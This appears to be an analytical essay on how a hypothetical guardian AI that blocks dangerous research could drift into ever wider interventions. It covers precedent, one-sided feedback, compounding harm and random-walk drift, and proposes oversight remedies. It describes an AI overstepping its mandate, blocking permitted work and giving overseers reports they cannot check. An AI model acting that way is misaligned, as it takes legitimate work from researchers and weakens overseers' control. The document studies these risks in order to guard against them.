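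Vermeule uses "jeopardy" for the objection that a precaution increases some other risk, and "perversity" for the objection that it increases the risk it is meant to prevent. Both could apply to closing the flu lab. Closing it delays a vaccine, and might also drive the research into secret labs with worse containment, which would make an engineered pandemic more likely.

But Vermeule's argument also counts against restraining the guardian too tightly. A rule that the guardian may never close a university lab is itself a precaution, and it risks a catastrophe that starts in such a lab. He thinks people who write constitutions should weigh all the risks, and he notes that the best achievable amount of abuse of power is above zero. He also argues that officials can be biased in any direction, in reply to people who defend precautionary rules as a correction for officials' biases.

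Sunstein and Vermeule both show that the guardian must count the risks of intervening as well as the risks of holding back. Neither shows that the two errors are equally harmful, so a guardian that counted both might still conclude that a pandemic would be thousands of times worse than a closed lab.

### Small harms that add up

A guardian could judge the harm of its first intervention correctly and still badly underestimate the total harm of many. Suppose n interventions do n² units of harm in total, so one does 1 unit, ten do 100, and a hundred do 10,000. If the guardian assumes that each intervention does as much harm as the first, it will estimate the harm of a hundred at 100 units, a hundredth of the real total.

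Harm could grow like this if each intervention makes the others worse. When the guardian closes one flu lab, the lab's researchers can move to another. By the fiftieth closure they may have nowhere to go, few people are left to train students, and scientists in neighbouring fields may avoid topics that could attract the guardian's attention. In the example, each intervention does one unit of harm by itself and two more for every intervention before it, so the nth does 2n − 1 units. The hundredth does 199, and all hundred together do 10,000.

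The mistake is therefore to assign every intervention the same harm, and a guardian can avoid it while still judging cases one at a time. With M at 99, a guardian that assigned the correct harm to each intervention would make its first at a risk of 1%, but would require a risk of 50% for its fiftieth and about 67% for its hundredth. A guardian that assigned a fixed harm would still be intervening at 1%.

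The harm may be hard to estimate, because the guardian has to decide which earlier interventions to count. Suppose it makes ten interventions in each of ten fields, such as laboratories, scientific journals and equipment makers, and counts each field separately. It will estimate the harm at 100 per field, or 1,000 in total, when the real figure is 10,000.

The order of the cases also matters. A guardian that used its first 99 interventions on minor threats would then leave a lab open at a 60% risk of catastrophe, because the hundredth intervention would do too much harm. It would do better to plan ahead and ignore more minor threats, or to reverse some earlier decisions.

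The square is only an illustration. Harm might grow more slowly if, for example, people found ways to work around the guardian. But counting every wrongful intervention as equally harmful must fail at some scale, as Bostrom's plotters show. Suppose each plotter would kill a million people and jailing an innocent person for life is as bad as one death. The guardian should then jail anyone whose probability of being a plotter is above a threshold of just under one in a million. If more than one person in a million is a plotter, everyone on earth is above that threshold before the guardian has looked at any evidence. A guardian that counted each wrongful jailing as equally harmful would try to jail the whole population, even though food production would collapse long before it finished. Bostrom doesn't recommend this, but it follows from applying a large cost ratio to one person at a time.

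### Errors that nobody sees

A guardian AI can weigh its interventions correctly only if it can find out when it was wrong. With one-sided feedback, it can find out afterwards about one kind of error but not the other.

Suppose the guardian leaves the flu lab open. If the threat was real, a pandemic follows and everyone can see the mistake. If it wasn't, the lab's safe record becomes evidence, perhaps weak, that such work is harmless.

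Now suppose the guardian closes the lab. No pandemic follows, whether the closure prevented one or the threat wasn't real. The guardian and the people overseeing it therefore can't tell from the outcome whether the closure was needed.

A guardian AI's overestimates of risk tend to last longer than its underestimates. If it closes a safe lab, it loses the evidence that would have corrected its mistake, but if it leaves a dangerous lab open, accidents and near misses can show that it was wrong.

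The harm from a needless closure is also hard to see, because nobody can name the people an unfinished vaccine would have saved. The guardian may therefore underestimate both how often it overreaches and how much harm this does.

Drug regulators have a similar problem. According to *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the American free-market foundation FEE, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suffers more for approving a bad drug than for failing to approve a good one. Newspapers can identify some of the people a bad drug killed and blame the agency. Those who die because a good drug wasn't available are in an "invisible graveyard", meaning that they are harder to identify.

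In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated how strict the agency should be if it wanted to minimise the expected harm from approving drugs that don't work and rejecting drugs that do. They estimated the harms from American data on the burden of disease. The usual standard allows a trial a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, a terminal illness for which they assumed no existing therapy, the best figure was 27.9%. In trials of the same size, the looser standard would also pass more of the drugs that work.

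The usual standard was too strict for pancreatic cancer, which fits the idea that regulators worry too much about the visible error, but it was too lenient for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. If fear of visible deaths were the whole explanation, the agency should be too strict about both. The results suggest that a single standard suits neither disease, because the costs of the two errors differ so much from one disease to the other. These figures come from a model with estimated costs and do not count the people who died from either error.

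Regulators can sometimes learn how much harm a delay did. If they eventually approve a drug, doctors can see how well it works and estimate how many patients it would have saved had it been approved earlier. A guardian that permanently closes a lab doesn't get this kind of evidence. The guardian has no career to protect, so it may not fear blame as an official does, but training it on people's ratings of its decisions could give it a similar bias.

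### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call a related problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. A later book chapter, *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), gives the example of people who return to restaurants they like and avoid those where they ate badly. If a bad restaurant happens to serve them a good meal, they go back and discover their mistake, but they never find out that a restaurant is good if their first meal there happened to be bad.

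Denrell and March show that this way of learning creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options, even in someone who has no particular dislike of risk or novelty. A guardian would often have to judge activities that are both risky and unfamiliar, such as new kinds of research.

Earlier work on the effect assumed that a learner might stop trying an option altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even if the learner only tries the option less often. In the paper's example, an option's results vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice. If the average result is positive, it tries the option ten more times; if negative, only once more. It then averages all the results.

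Suppose the first two results average +1. The ten new results dilute them, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new result dilutes them much less, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the final averages tend to be too low. Their mean is −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of them are negative.

Denrell's general result is that

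expected final average = u + Cov(x, 1/(k + n)),

where u is the option's true average, x is the sum of the first k results, and n is the number of later tries. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. If a better start leads to more tries, 1/(k + n) falls as x rises, so the learner underestimates the option on average. This is true for any distribution of results, but the bias disappears as the number of tries becomes very large.

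Simple averaging ignores how much evidence the learner has, which is part of the problem. A Bayesian learner takes this into account because it starts with a range of possibilities and revises their probabilities as evidence arrives. Denrell shows that the beliefs of such learners are correct on average. If a rational learner could predict that the next results would lower its estimate, it would already have lowered it.

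Most Bayesian learners nevertheless end up too pessimistic. In Denrell's simulations, half the options were better than zero and half were worse, and the learners knew this. Yet 53.4% of them ended with a negative estimate, rising to 57.7% when the results were noisier. The average estimate can still be right because the pessimists have seen less evidence, which makes their estimates less extreme than the optimists'.

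### Applying the effect to a guardian

For a guardian, the option is a kind of activity, such as flu research, and the guardian tries it by not intervening. The result is whatever good or harm follows, so underestimating the option means overestimating its danger. The guardian may start with no bad experience of the activity, only a high estimate of its danger made before the lab started work.

The effect is harder to apply to catastrophes because they are so rare. Denrell's proof that most learners become too pessimistic assumes that results are spread symmetrically around their average, but flu research would go well in nearly every year and might kill millions in one. If the risk of a pandemic is one in two hundred a year, a guardian that watches a lab for two years has a 99% chance of seeing none. If it learned only from pandemics, it would probably come to think the work safer than it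 is.

A guardian is more likely to become too pessimistic if it learns from events more frequent than catastrophes, such as minor accidents and failed inspections. A few bad inspections might lead it to close most labs of a certain type, and it would then have few inspections left to correct its estimate of their risk.

The guardian could also lose knowledge it already had by closing labs. Meyer and Zwiebel's *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (2007) models an organisation that accepts or rejects a series of related opportunities. Each time it accepts one, it gets more precise information for later decisions, but when it rejects one, its information returns to a basic level. Similarly, a guardian might become better at judging flu labs while they were open, and worse after it closed them and their researchers moved to other fields.

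The hot stove effect explains why a mistaken estimate can last, but it doesn't make the estimate grow. A guardian might wrongly keep every flu lab closed for a century without interfering with a journal or a university course. Its needless interventions would increase if new activities kept appearing and it misjudged some of them, but that increase alone would not make it more willing to intervene in the next case.

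### Letting some cases run

One remedy is for the guardian's overseers to make it leave some cases alone and see what happens. Suppose it would stop 1,000 minor projects a year because it thinks each has a one in ten chance of causing a small accident. The overseers could choose 50 at random and let them go ahead. If the guardian is right, about five will cause accidents. If none do, its estimate is probably too high, because 50 projects that risky have only about a 0.5% chance of all going well. The choice must be random because the guardian might pick the safest projects, which would reveal little about the others.

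If the guardian was right, this test leads to about five accidents. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off in general terms. Slower or less precise learning makes people more willing to try risky and new options, but it also makes them more likely to persist with bad ones.

Letting a risky activity go ahead to test the guardian's estimate is too dangerous when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Suppose the guardian estimates that a flu lab has a one in two hundred chance of causing a pandemic each year. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower, about 600 labs would have to run for a year without causing one. If the guardian's estimate was right, this test would cause about three pandemics on average.

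Overseers can therefore run such tests only where mistakes would be tolerable, and must then judge whether the results apply to larger dangers. A guardian that exaggerates the risk of minor chemical spills may be quite accurate about viruses. It could sometimes get more relevant evidence by letting a flu lab continue in a more secure building and recording any leaks that are caught inside it. This would still slow the research, and the virus might escape.

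The guardian could also judge cases in simulation, without putting the public at risk. But if it overestimates how easily a flu virus adapts to humans, it may build the same mistake into the simulation, and the simulated labs would then cause pandemics that real labs would not. Its overseers could check the simulation against real labs that were allowed to run, including some chosen at random. Simulation could therefore reduce the number of real tests needed but not replace them.

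A superintelligence might need very few real tests because it could study the causes of danger directly, unlike a diner who had a bad meal and knows nothing about the kitchen. After closing the flu lab, it could test the stored viruses in a sealed facility to see whether they spread between animals. It would also know about the hot stove effect, so it could treat its beliefs about banned activities as less certain.

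This would help most when the danger depends on physical facts. The risk from the flu lab also depends on whether someone would have read the published methods, wanted to cause a pandemic and managed to make the virus. If the guardian prevented publication, it couldn't find out from tests on the stored viruses what that person would have done. Greater intelligence would help it use the remaining evidence, but Denrell's Bayesian learners already make the best decisions their evidence allows, and most are still too pessimistic. A guardian in the same position could overreach in many cases without reasoning badly.

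Even if the guardian could accurately estimate what would have happened without it, its overseers might not be able to check. If it reported that closing a lab had prevented a pandemic, they would see only that no pandemic had happened, which would also be true if the closure had been unnecessary. They could examine its reasons as far as they understood them, but would otherwise have to rely on how accurate its predictions had been in cases where they let events proceed without its intervention.

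## How one decision becomes a reason for the next

Fixed error costs alone don't explain why the guardian's boundary would move. In the fourth step of the argument, it moves because each decision becomes a precedent for later cases. Courts have long worked this way, and legal theorists and economists have studied when precedent keeps a rule stable and when it lets the rule drift.

### Binding and persuasive precedents

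A judge must follow a binding precedent in any later case it covers, even if the judge thinks the result is wrong. If the precedent is only persuasive, the judge can weigh it against other considerations and decide differently.

A judge can follow, distinguish or overrule an earlier decision. Following it means deciding the new case the same way. Distinguishing it means accepting it as correct but pointing to a relevant difference that takes the new case outside it. Overruling it means replacing it with a new rule. If the guardian once left a vaccine lab alone, it could follow that decision by leaving a second lab alone, distinguish it by treating the second lab differently because that lab publishes its methods, or overrule it and close both.

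*Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint* argues from American case law that vertical precedents, which come from a higher court, constrain judges differently from horizontal ones, which come from the same court. A guardian's own past decisions would be horizontal precedents, while the rulings of a court-like body above it, such as Neyman suggests for his night watchman, would be vertical. The guardian would presumably have no power to overrule the vertical ones.

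### A severity scale from 0 to 10

Suppose that every case has a severity between 0 and 10, that nothing else about it matters, and that the guardian must always follow its precedents. It has intervened at 6 and declined to intervene at 4. It must now intervene in any case at 6 or above, because such a case is at least as serious as one it has already acted on. By the same reasoning, it must not intervene at 4 or below, so it is free to decide only the cases between 4 and 6.

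A case at 5 arrives and the guardian intervenes, which narrows the open range to between 4 and 5. It may then intervene at 4.5 and at 4.2, but never at 4, because of the recorded refusal there. That refusal limits the expansion to two points, however strongly the guardian leans toward intervening.

The expansion also slows. If new cases fall evenly across the scale and the guardian intervenes in every open one, a fifth of all cases are open at first. Each open case halves the open range on average, so after five of them only about one case in 160 is still open. The guardian keeps intervening above the boundary, but it rarely meets a case that could move the boundary.

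A guardian with its own threshold may stop widening its interventions even sooner. If it thinks intervention is worthwhile only above 4.7, it will intervene at 5 and decline at 4.6, and its precedents will converge on 4.7, where it would have drawn the line without them.

Strict binding makes mistakes permanent. If the intervention at 5 was needless, the guardian must still repeat it in every similar case. A mistaken refusal to intervene at 4 is also permanent, and could do far more harm.

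### Refusals that leave no record

The cap depends on the refusal at 4, and refusals can easily go unrecorded. The guardian leaves behind an order, an empty building and probably a complaint when it closes a lab, but nothing when it looks at a lab and moves on. A system that watched the whole world would pass over millions of activities a day without appearing to decide a case.

Without recorded refusals, the open range runs from 6 down to 0. A guardian whose own threshold is 4.7 would still stop at 4.7, because the lack of refusals removes a limit but gives it no reason to go lower.

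Persuasive precedents could give the guardian a reason to intervene in lower-scoring cases. Suppose that, for consistency, it intervenes in any case within half a point of one where it intervened before. After acting at 5, it will act at 4.5, then 4, then 3.5, and it can reach the bottom of the scale if each new case is within half a point of an earlier one. The chain from the flu lab to the university course works this way.

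One intervention leads to the next when the guardian treats its past interventions as precedents but ignores the cases where it declined to intervene. Counting both equally stops this. Suppose the guardian decides each open case by following the nearest earlier decision, and it has intervened at 4.5 and declined at 4. A case at 4.2 is closer to 4, so the guardian declines again.

### Cases that differ in a new respect

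The cap can also fail when the refusals are on record, because real cases differ in more than severity. The philosopher John Horty's reason model of precedent defines precisely what an earlier decision rules out in such cases.

In this model, a case contains reasons for each outcome. The decision-maker picks an outcome and states which reasons justify it. This ranks those reasons above all the opposing reasons in the case. Later decision-makers may make any decision consistent with the rankings so far.

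Suppose a lab's work may lead to a vaccine and the lab has a government licence, but its virus is adapting to mammals. The guardian leaves the lab alone and gives the possible vaccine as its reason. It has now ranked a possible vaccine above adaptation to mammals. If a second lab has the same virus and the same chance of a vaccine but no licence, the guardian must leave that lab alone too.

A third lab is like the second but also publishes its full methods online. The guardian may close this one without contradicting its earlier decisions, because it has never ranked a possible vaccine above adaptation and publication together. Yet the third lab might score no higher than the first on any sensible scale of severity.

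The wording of a refusal therefore matters a great deal, because a narrow reason protects few later cases. If the guardian had cited both the vaccine and the licence as its reason for sparing the first lab, it would have been free to close the second.

Legal theorists more often describe distinguishing as amending a rule. A later court may add an exception to the earlier rule, but the amended rule must still give the same result in the earlier case. According to *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint*, Horty argues that the two accounts permit exactly the same decisions. Real courts sometimes go further and narrow a precedent by citing facts that the earlier court never relied on. A guardian that did this could claim that the licence was a reason for its earlier decision, even though it had not relied on the licence at the time.

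A guardian can justify either restraint or intervention by pointing to differences between a new case and an earlier one. Closing a flu lab doesn't commit it to closing a university course, since the course has benefits that the lab lacked. But a guardian that leans toward intervention may treat its past interventions as precedents and find reasons why its past refusals don't apply, and each choice could be defensible by itself. New technology would keep creating differences that it could cite.

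### Judges with opposite biases

Human judges have leanings too. *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) models what happens to the law when such judges inherit one another's rules, using the example of courts deciding when a dog's owner must pay for a bite. In the model, the owner should pay if the dog's aggressiveness and the victim's quietness, each measured from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1.

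The first judge considers only how aggressive the dog is and makes the owner pay if its aggressiveness exceeds some cut-off. Because quietness is evenly distributed, a dog's aggressiveness equals the probability that its owner ought to pay. The judge's best cut-off is therefore the intervention threshold, O/(O + M), where O is now the cost the judge assigns to wrongly making an owner pay and M the cost of wrongly letting one off. Some judges favour owners, an equal number favour victims, and the rest weigh the two errors as society does.

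A later judge can't change the first cut-off but can distinguish the case by bringing in the victim's behaviour. This takes effort, so judges do it only if they gain enough from the change. In one of the paper's examples, a judge who dislikes dogs makes every owner pay. A second judge, who dislikes people, then excuses the owner of any dog that was provoked. This is the right result for owners of golden retrievers but the wrong one for owners of pit bulls. A moderate judge would have drawn a better line, but might not have thought the improvement worth the effort.

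Let A₁ be the first judge's cut-off and A₂ the one the second judge would have chosen in the first judge's place. After the second judge's change, the probabilities of the two errors are

wrongly charged: ½(1 − A₂)² × [A₁² + (1 − A₁)²]

wrongly let off: ½A₂² × [A₁² + (1 − A₁)²].

The term in square brackets is the same in both, so the first judge affects the total number of errors but not their ratio, which depends only on the second judge. The bracketed term is ½ if the first judge was balanced and close to 1 if extreme.

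In any one history, the last judge's bias decides which error is more common. The result is more hopeful when averaged over all possible histories. The second judge is as likely to favour one side as the other, so if changing the rule takes little effort, the change does not increase the expected loss from bias. It also makes the rule more accurate, because the rule now takes account of more facts. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, call this result the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who thought that judges' eccentricities balance one another.

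### When one system decides every case

If every decision comes from one guardian, or from copies with the same bias, no opposite bias offsets it. Suppose both judges in the model consider wrongly letting an owner off nine times as bad as wrongly charging one, so both would choose a cut-off of 0.1. Under the first rule, 90% of owners pay, and 40.5% of all owners pay wrongly. After the second judge takes the victim's behaviour into account, 82.8% pay, and 33.2% of all owners pay wrongly. Under both rules, owners wrongly charged outnumber those wrongly let off by 81 to 1.

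The judges' shared lean stays the same size, and the rule applies to slightly fewer people. This counts against the idea that precedent alone turns a constant lean into expansion. The result depends on the assumption that the judges dislike every error, including those that favour the side they prefer, and so use new facts to avoid mistakes in both directions. A guardian that looked only for facts that justified intervening would not behave this way.

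*Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models judges who can replace a rule outright. A judge does so when the squared distance between the existing cut-off and the one the judge prefers is at least 2k, where k is the cost of making a change. If k is 0.02, a judge keeps any cut-off less than 0.2 away from the preferred one and replaces the rest. Judges with strongly opposed views may then overrule one another forever, and the law does not tend to improve.

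Judges with identical views would have no reason to overrule one another. A line of identical guardians would therefore produce very stable law. That stability would show only that the guardians agreed, though people might take it as a sign of good judgement. None of the guardians would reopen a needless closure without new evidence, and the closure itself makes such evidence less likely to turn up.

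### Gradual change toward a limit

In both models, a judge pays the same price for a small change as for a large one. Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, assume instead that larger departures cost more, because the judge must write an opinion that presents the new rule as consistent with the old ones. Each judge then moves the rule only part of the way:

new boundary = (c × old boundary + preferred boundary)/(1 + c),

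where c measures how quickly the cost rises with the size of the change.

If a guardian inherits a boundary of 6 on the severity scale, would prefer 3, and has a c of 4, its first five decisions move the boundary to 5.4, 4.92, 4.54, 4.23 and 3.98. An observer would see the steady widening that the argument for expansion predicts, although each step is only four fifths as long as the one before. The boundary is at 3.03 after twenty decisions and never passes 3.

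A long run of small extensions is therefore weak evidence that the expansion has no limit. Overseers would learn more by checking whether the extensions are getting smaller. If judges with different preferences take turns, the boundary keeps shifting slightly around their average preference.

Fernandez and Ponzetto also describe a case in which rules become more extreme than any judge wants. Suppose judges may never revise an earlier cut-off but may distinguish cases on irrelevant grounds, such as the colour of the dog. Since colour can't help them draw a better line, they can use it only to make every owner pay or to let every owner off. A judge who strongly dislikes the existing cut-off will prefer one of these extremes to keeping it. Later judges, strictly bound by precedent, then can't bring the dog's aggressiveness back into the rule.

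By the same reasoning, a guardian that preferred a boundary of 0.1 on the severity scale but inherited a fixed boundary of 5 would rather intervene everywhere than keep the inherited boundary, because intervening everywhere is only 0.1 points from its preference. A rigid limit could thus produce more intervention than a flexible one. Fernandez and Ponzetto reject the strict version as a description of real courts because courts seldom end up with such extreme rules, but people could build a guardian that worked this way.

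They also study analogies between different areas of law. In 1896 a New York court held a steamboat company responsible for its passengers as an innkeeper is for guests, reasoning that a steamer is practically a floating inn. In their model, such an analogy pulls the two rules toward each other, each by less than half the distance between them. If the right boundary is 3 for laboratories and 8 for university courses, analogy might move them to 4 and 7. The guardian would interfere more with courses, as the argument for expansion predicts, but less with labs. For the analogy to move only the boundary for courses, the guardian would have to apply its lab precedents to courses and never apply its course precedents to labs.

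### Slippery slopes

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh examines how one decision can change the conditions for the next, including in ways that don't depend on judges' reasoning. He defines a slippery slope as any situation where a first decision, which you may like, materially raises the chance that others will make a second one that you oppose. His running example is a gun registration law that might lead to gun confiscation.

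One mechanism is tolerance of small changes. People may ignore a registration law because they are too busy to worry about small things, and ignore the next small law for the same reason, until the laws together come close to confiscation. This could easily affect the people overseeing a guardian. A government is unlikely to start a diplomatic crisis when the guardian closes one lab, or when it closes one more after fifty. The guardian wouldn't get tired or distracted, but it could make the same mistake if it checked only that each case was a small step from the last. It could avoid this by also comparing each case with its original mandate.

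One decision can also lead to the next by changing attitudes. Once people have to register their guns, they may come to regard owning one as a privilege that the government grants and can take away. Similarly, after ten years of closures, the public might think of virus research as something scientists do with the guardian's permission. Even a guardian with fixed goals could treat its own record as evidence of what its mandate means. Its developers might also train a successor on that record. If the record contained mostly interventions, the successor would learn that intervening is normal.

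Registration could also make confiscation easier, since the government would know which houses to search. An earlier intervention can lower the guardian's threshold in the same way. If closing the first lab gives the guardian inspectors and equipment that halve the cost of the next closure, O falls from 1 to 0.5. With M at 99, the threshold drops from 1% to about 0.5%, even if the first closure sets no precedent. The threshold would keep falling only if each further closure reduced O again.

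Volokh stresses that none of these mechanisms is automatic. Setting up a police force may lead to arming it and eventually to a police state, as has happened in some places, but most people accept the risk because they need police. Critics of slippery slope arguments ask why a legal system that protects valuable ideas today would stop protecting them merely because it had banned some others. They also point out that slippery slopes can run in either direction. If the guardian spares the flu lab, that decision may become a reason to spare a much more dangerous one later.

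A guardian's position also differs from the one Volokh analyses, because he is mainly concerned with what other people will do later. He leaves aside people who fear their own future choices, such as someone giving up smoking who keeps no cigarettes in the house. A guardian that writes its own precedents is in much the same position as that smoker. Its builders can decide in advance which precedents will be available to it.

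### Publishing refusals with reasons

The guardian could be required to publish its decisions not to intervene, with reasons, and to give them the same weight as precedents as its interventions. This would restore the cap at 4 on the severity scale and give researchers precedents to cite when the guardian scrutinizes them.

The guardian couldn't write an opinion on each of the millions of activities it ignores, so it would have to choose which ones to write about. Refusals in close cases are the most useful, because a refusal at 4 limits the guardian far more than a refusal at 0.5. The selection would also have to cover many kinds of case. If cases differ in ten yes-or-no respects, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a refusal in one may have little bearing on the others.

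Broadly worded reasons for not intervening would make up for some of this. The overseers could require the guardian to justify a refusal to intervene by the fewest facts that support it, so that the refusal counts against intervening in every later case with those facts. They could also require it to list every fact it relied on when it did intervene, which would limit how many later cases that decision applied to. These rules would deliberately bias the record toward restraint, opposite to the guardian's own bias toward intervention.

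Under this remedy, a mistaken but binding refusal could force the guardian to stand by during a real catastrophe, so the overseers would need a way to overrule it quickly. Published refusals would also reveal to a would-be attacker which activities the guardian leaves alone. The guardian could withhold the most dangerous details, but withholding more would make the refusal less useful to everyone else.

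### Panels whose members lean in opposite directions

Another remedy is to restore the diversity that a single decision-maker lacks. Suppose three members vote on each case, and they favour intervention when the severity is above 3, 5 and 7 respectively. A majority then favours intervention only when the severity is above 5, so the member most inclined to intervene can't lower the boundary alone. Three copies of that member would put it at 3.

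Replacing one member can upset this balance. If a second member who prefers 3 replaces the one who prefers 7, the boundary moves from 5 to 3, although one member still disagrees. Real panels may do worse than a simple vote suggests. Gennaioli and Shleifer cite studies of American judges in which panel members sometimes adopted the majority's bias instead of compromising on a moderate position. AI members might do the same if they read one another's arguments before voting, so it may be safer to have them vote first.

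A mixed panel also corrects only for biases that differ among its members. If all three members descend from the same model and overestimate the danger of flu research tenfold, their opposite leans won't reveal the mistake. The panel's middle threshold may also be wrong. Members who judge a missed catastrophe to be 1, 9 and 99 times as bad as overreach have thresholds for intervening of 50%, 10% and 1%, so the majority will act at 10%. If the true ratio is 99, the panel will fail to stop many cases that it should have stopped.

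Panel members with opposite biases would be less reliable if they took turns deciding alone than if they voted together. If overruling is easy, they may reverse one another, closing a lab one year and reopening it the next. In the overruling model, Gennaioli and Shleifer find one way for the law to settle on the best rule even when few judges are unbiased. Overruling must take less effort for the unbiased judges than for the biased ones, and the biased ones must not be so extreme that they overrule anyway. For a guardian, this suggests a separate review body that can easily reverse an intervention, while the guardian must give a long justification to reinstate it.

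## When a constant lean becomes continuing expansion

The last two steps of the argument for expansion are that nothing equally strong pushes the guardian's boundary back, and that its interventions therefore widen steadily. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how strong the push would have to be. It assumes that the guardian gives weight to precedents but is not bound by them, because strictly binding precedents would eventually leave the boundary almost no room to move.

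### A boundary that moves in steps

In the model, each borderline decision moves the boundary by one step. The guardian intervenes with probability q, which moves the boundary outward, because similar cases now look more like cases for intervention. Otherwise it declines, which moves the boundary inward. After n decisions the boundary has moved outward by an average of

n(2q − 1)

steps, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the actual position tends to be from that average, is

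2√(nq(1 − q)).

Mathematicians call this a random walk. Its drift, the average movement per decision, is 2q − 1.

A guardian with no lean has a q of 0.5 and no drift, but its boundary still moves at random. The standard deviation of its position is 10 steps after 100 decisions and 100 steps after 10,000, so the boundary can end up far from the mandate by chance, with either direction equally likely. If q is 0.6, the boundary moves outward by an average of 20 steps after 100 decisions and 2,000 after 10,000, with standard deviations of about 9.8 and 98.

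The drift grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the random movement grows only with the square root of that number. Even a slight lean therefore dominates eventually, though it may take a long time to show. The average movement overtakes the standard deviation after 24 decisions if q is 0.6, but only after about 2,500 if q is 0.51.

The boundary moves inward only when a refusal is recorded. If refusals go unrecorded and leave the boundary in place, even a guardian with a q of 0.5 moves it 50 steps outward in 100 decisions.

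### A lean that weakens with distance

With q fixed at 0.6, the guardian is as ready to intervene after moving 2,000 steps as it was at the start. Suppose instead that

q = 0.6 − 0.002x,

where x is the number of steps the boundary has already moved. The guardian now has a restoring force, meaning anything that makes intervention less likely the further the boundary has moved outward. At 50 steps q is exactly 0.5 and the drift is zero. Beyond 50 the boundary tends to come back. Its expected position after n decisions is 50(1 − 0.996ⁿ).

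| Decisions | q fixed at 0.6: expected position (standard deviation) | q = 0.6 − 0.002x: expected position (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 (10) | 16.5 (8) |
| 300 | 60 (17) | 35 (11) |
| 1,000 | 200 (31) | 49 (11) |
| 10,000 | 2,000 (98) | 50 (11) |

After 100 decisions, the two expected positions are less than half a standard deviation apart, so overseers could hardly tell a boundary that will stop moving from one that won't. They could learn more by comparing recent decisions with early ones. With the restoring force, about 58 of the first 100 decisions go outward, which is too close to 60 for overseers to notice the difference. Only about 50 of decisions 901 to 1,000 do.

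If q starts at q₀ and falls by r with each step, the boundary settles near (q₀ − 0.5)/r. Raising q₀ from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the resting point from 50 to 100, and making the force ten times weaker moves it from 50 to 500. A weak force may therefore stop the expansion only at a point that nobody would accept. If q falls from 0.6 but levels off at 0.55, the boundary keeps moving outward by an average of one step every ten decisions. For the argument, a push counts as "equally strong" only if it brings q down to one half.

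Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted nearly the same equation to language models that were holding conversations of several turns. In one task the models played customers with a goal, such as booking a flight. At each turn the researchers measured how far a model's predictions for its next words diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that had the original goal in front of it. They then fitted

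change in divergence = a + b × current divergence.

When b is negative, it indicates a restoring force, and the divergence settles at −a/b. For the guardian in the table, a = 0.2 and b = −0.004, so the divergence settles at 50. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it settled at 20.4 on the researchers' own scale. The researchers concluded that drift tends to level off instead of accumulating.

The conversations were short, and one of the tasks lasted only eight turns. In such a short record, b tends to look negative even for a quantity that follows a random walk, because the highest points are mostly followed by lower ones. A model that loses track of a flight booking is also very different from a guardian that extends its authority. But overseers could still use the method by plotting each movement of the boundary against the distance it had already moved.

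### Why the lean should weaken

A guardian that reweighs the real costs in each case should eventually stop expanding its interventions, because cases further from its mandate are usually less dangerous. Suppose the risk halves with each step away from the flu lab, from one in 200 for the lab to one in 400 for the second lab, one in 800 for the equipment supplier, one in 1,600 for the journal and one in 3,200 for the university course. A guardian that considers a missed pandemic 999 times as bad as a needless intervention should intervene only when the risk exceeds one in 1,000, so it should stop after the supplier.

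The guardian's estimates will contain errors, which may sometimes lead it to act against the journal. But it would have to overestimate the risk more than threefold to act against the course, and large errors are presumably rarer than small ones, so it is less likely to intervene against more distant targets. Overreach may also do more harm at a distance, since more people depend on what universities teach than on one lab's work.

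A constant cost ratio therefore does not guarantee a constant q. If the ratio stays fixed while the danger falls, q falls too, and the guardian's boundary widens and then stops. The boundary keeps moving only if the guardian remains more likely than not to intervene, however far out the cases are.

Even a guardian that overestimates every risk tenfold can stop widening its interventions. Each step outward halves the risk, so three steps reduce it eightfold and four reduce it sixteenfold, which means the bias moves the boundary out by a little over three extra steps. One-sided feedback can make such overestimates last, but a bias of fixed size does not keep the boundary moving.

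Danger does not always fall with distance, however, because an intervention can create new dangers. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the legal and economic scholars Rizzo and Whitman give the example of publicly funded health care. Once taxpayers bear the cost of other people's risky habits, voters who used to oppose regulating those habits may come to support limits on fatty food, because their incentives have changed even though their values haven't. More generally, when a restriction has unexpected bad effects, a further restriction can look like the solution.

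The same could happen after the guardian closed the licensed flu labs. If some researchers carried on in their garages, garages would become more dangerous, and a guardian that estimated the risk correctly might start to monitor them. If that drove the work into people's kitchens, it might monitor those as well. The guardian would keep expanding its monitoring because real danger kept appearing in places it didn't yet cover.

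The guardian might also use lighter measures in less dangerous cases. If a case is half as dangerous and the measure does half as much harm, intervening is as easy to justify as before. The guardian might close the lab, inspect the supplier and require the lecturer to file a form, and each measure could be expected to prevent more harm than it causes. The guardian's reach would grow while its measures became milder, and the restoring force would appear only if the guardian also counted the combined harm of all the forms and inspections.

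### Measuring from the latest precedent

The restoring force depends on x, the distance from the mandate. If the guardian compares each new case only with its latest precedent, it measures a distance of about one step every time, however far the boundary has moved. Its q then stays near 0.6, and the boundary drifts without limit.

Judges can make the same mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, a blog excerpt from Volokh's article on slippery slopes, explains that legal rules are vague at the edges, so observers will accept a range of decisions. Other judges on a panel can't debate every detail and tend to let a small extension pass. Academics and journalists find a small mistake less interesting to write about than a big one.

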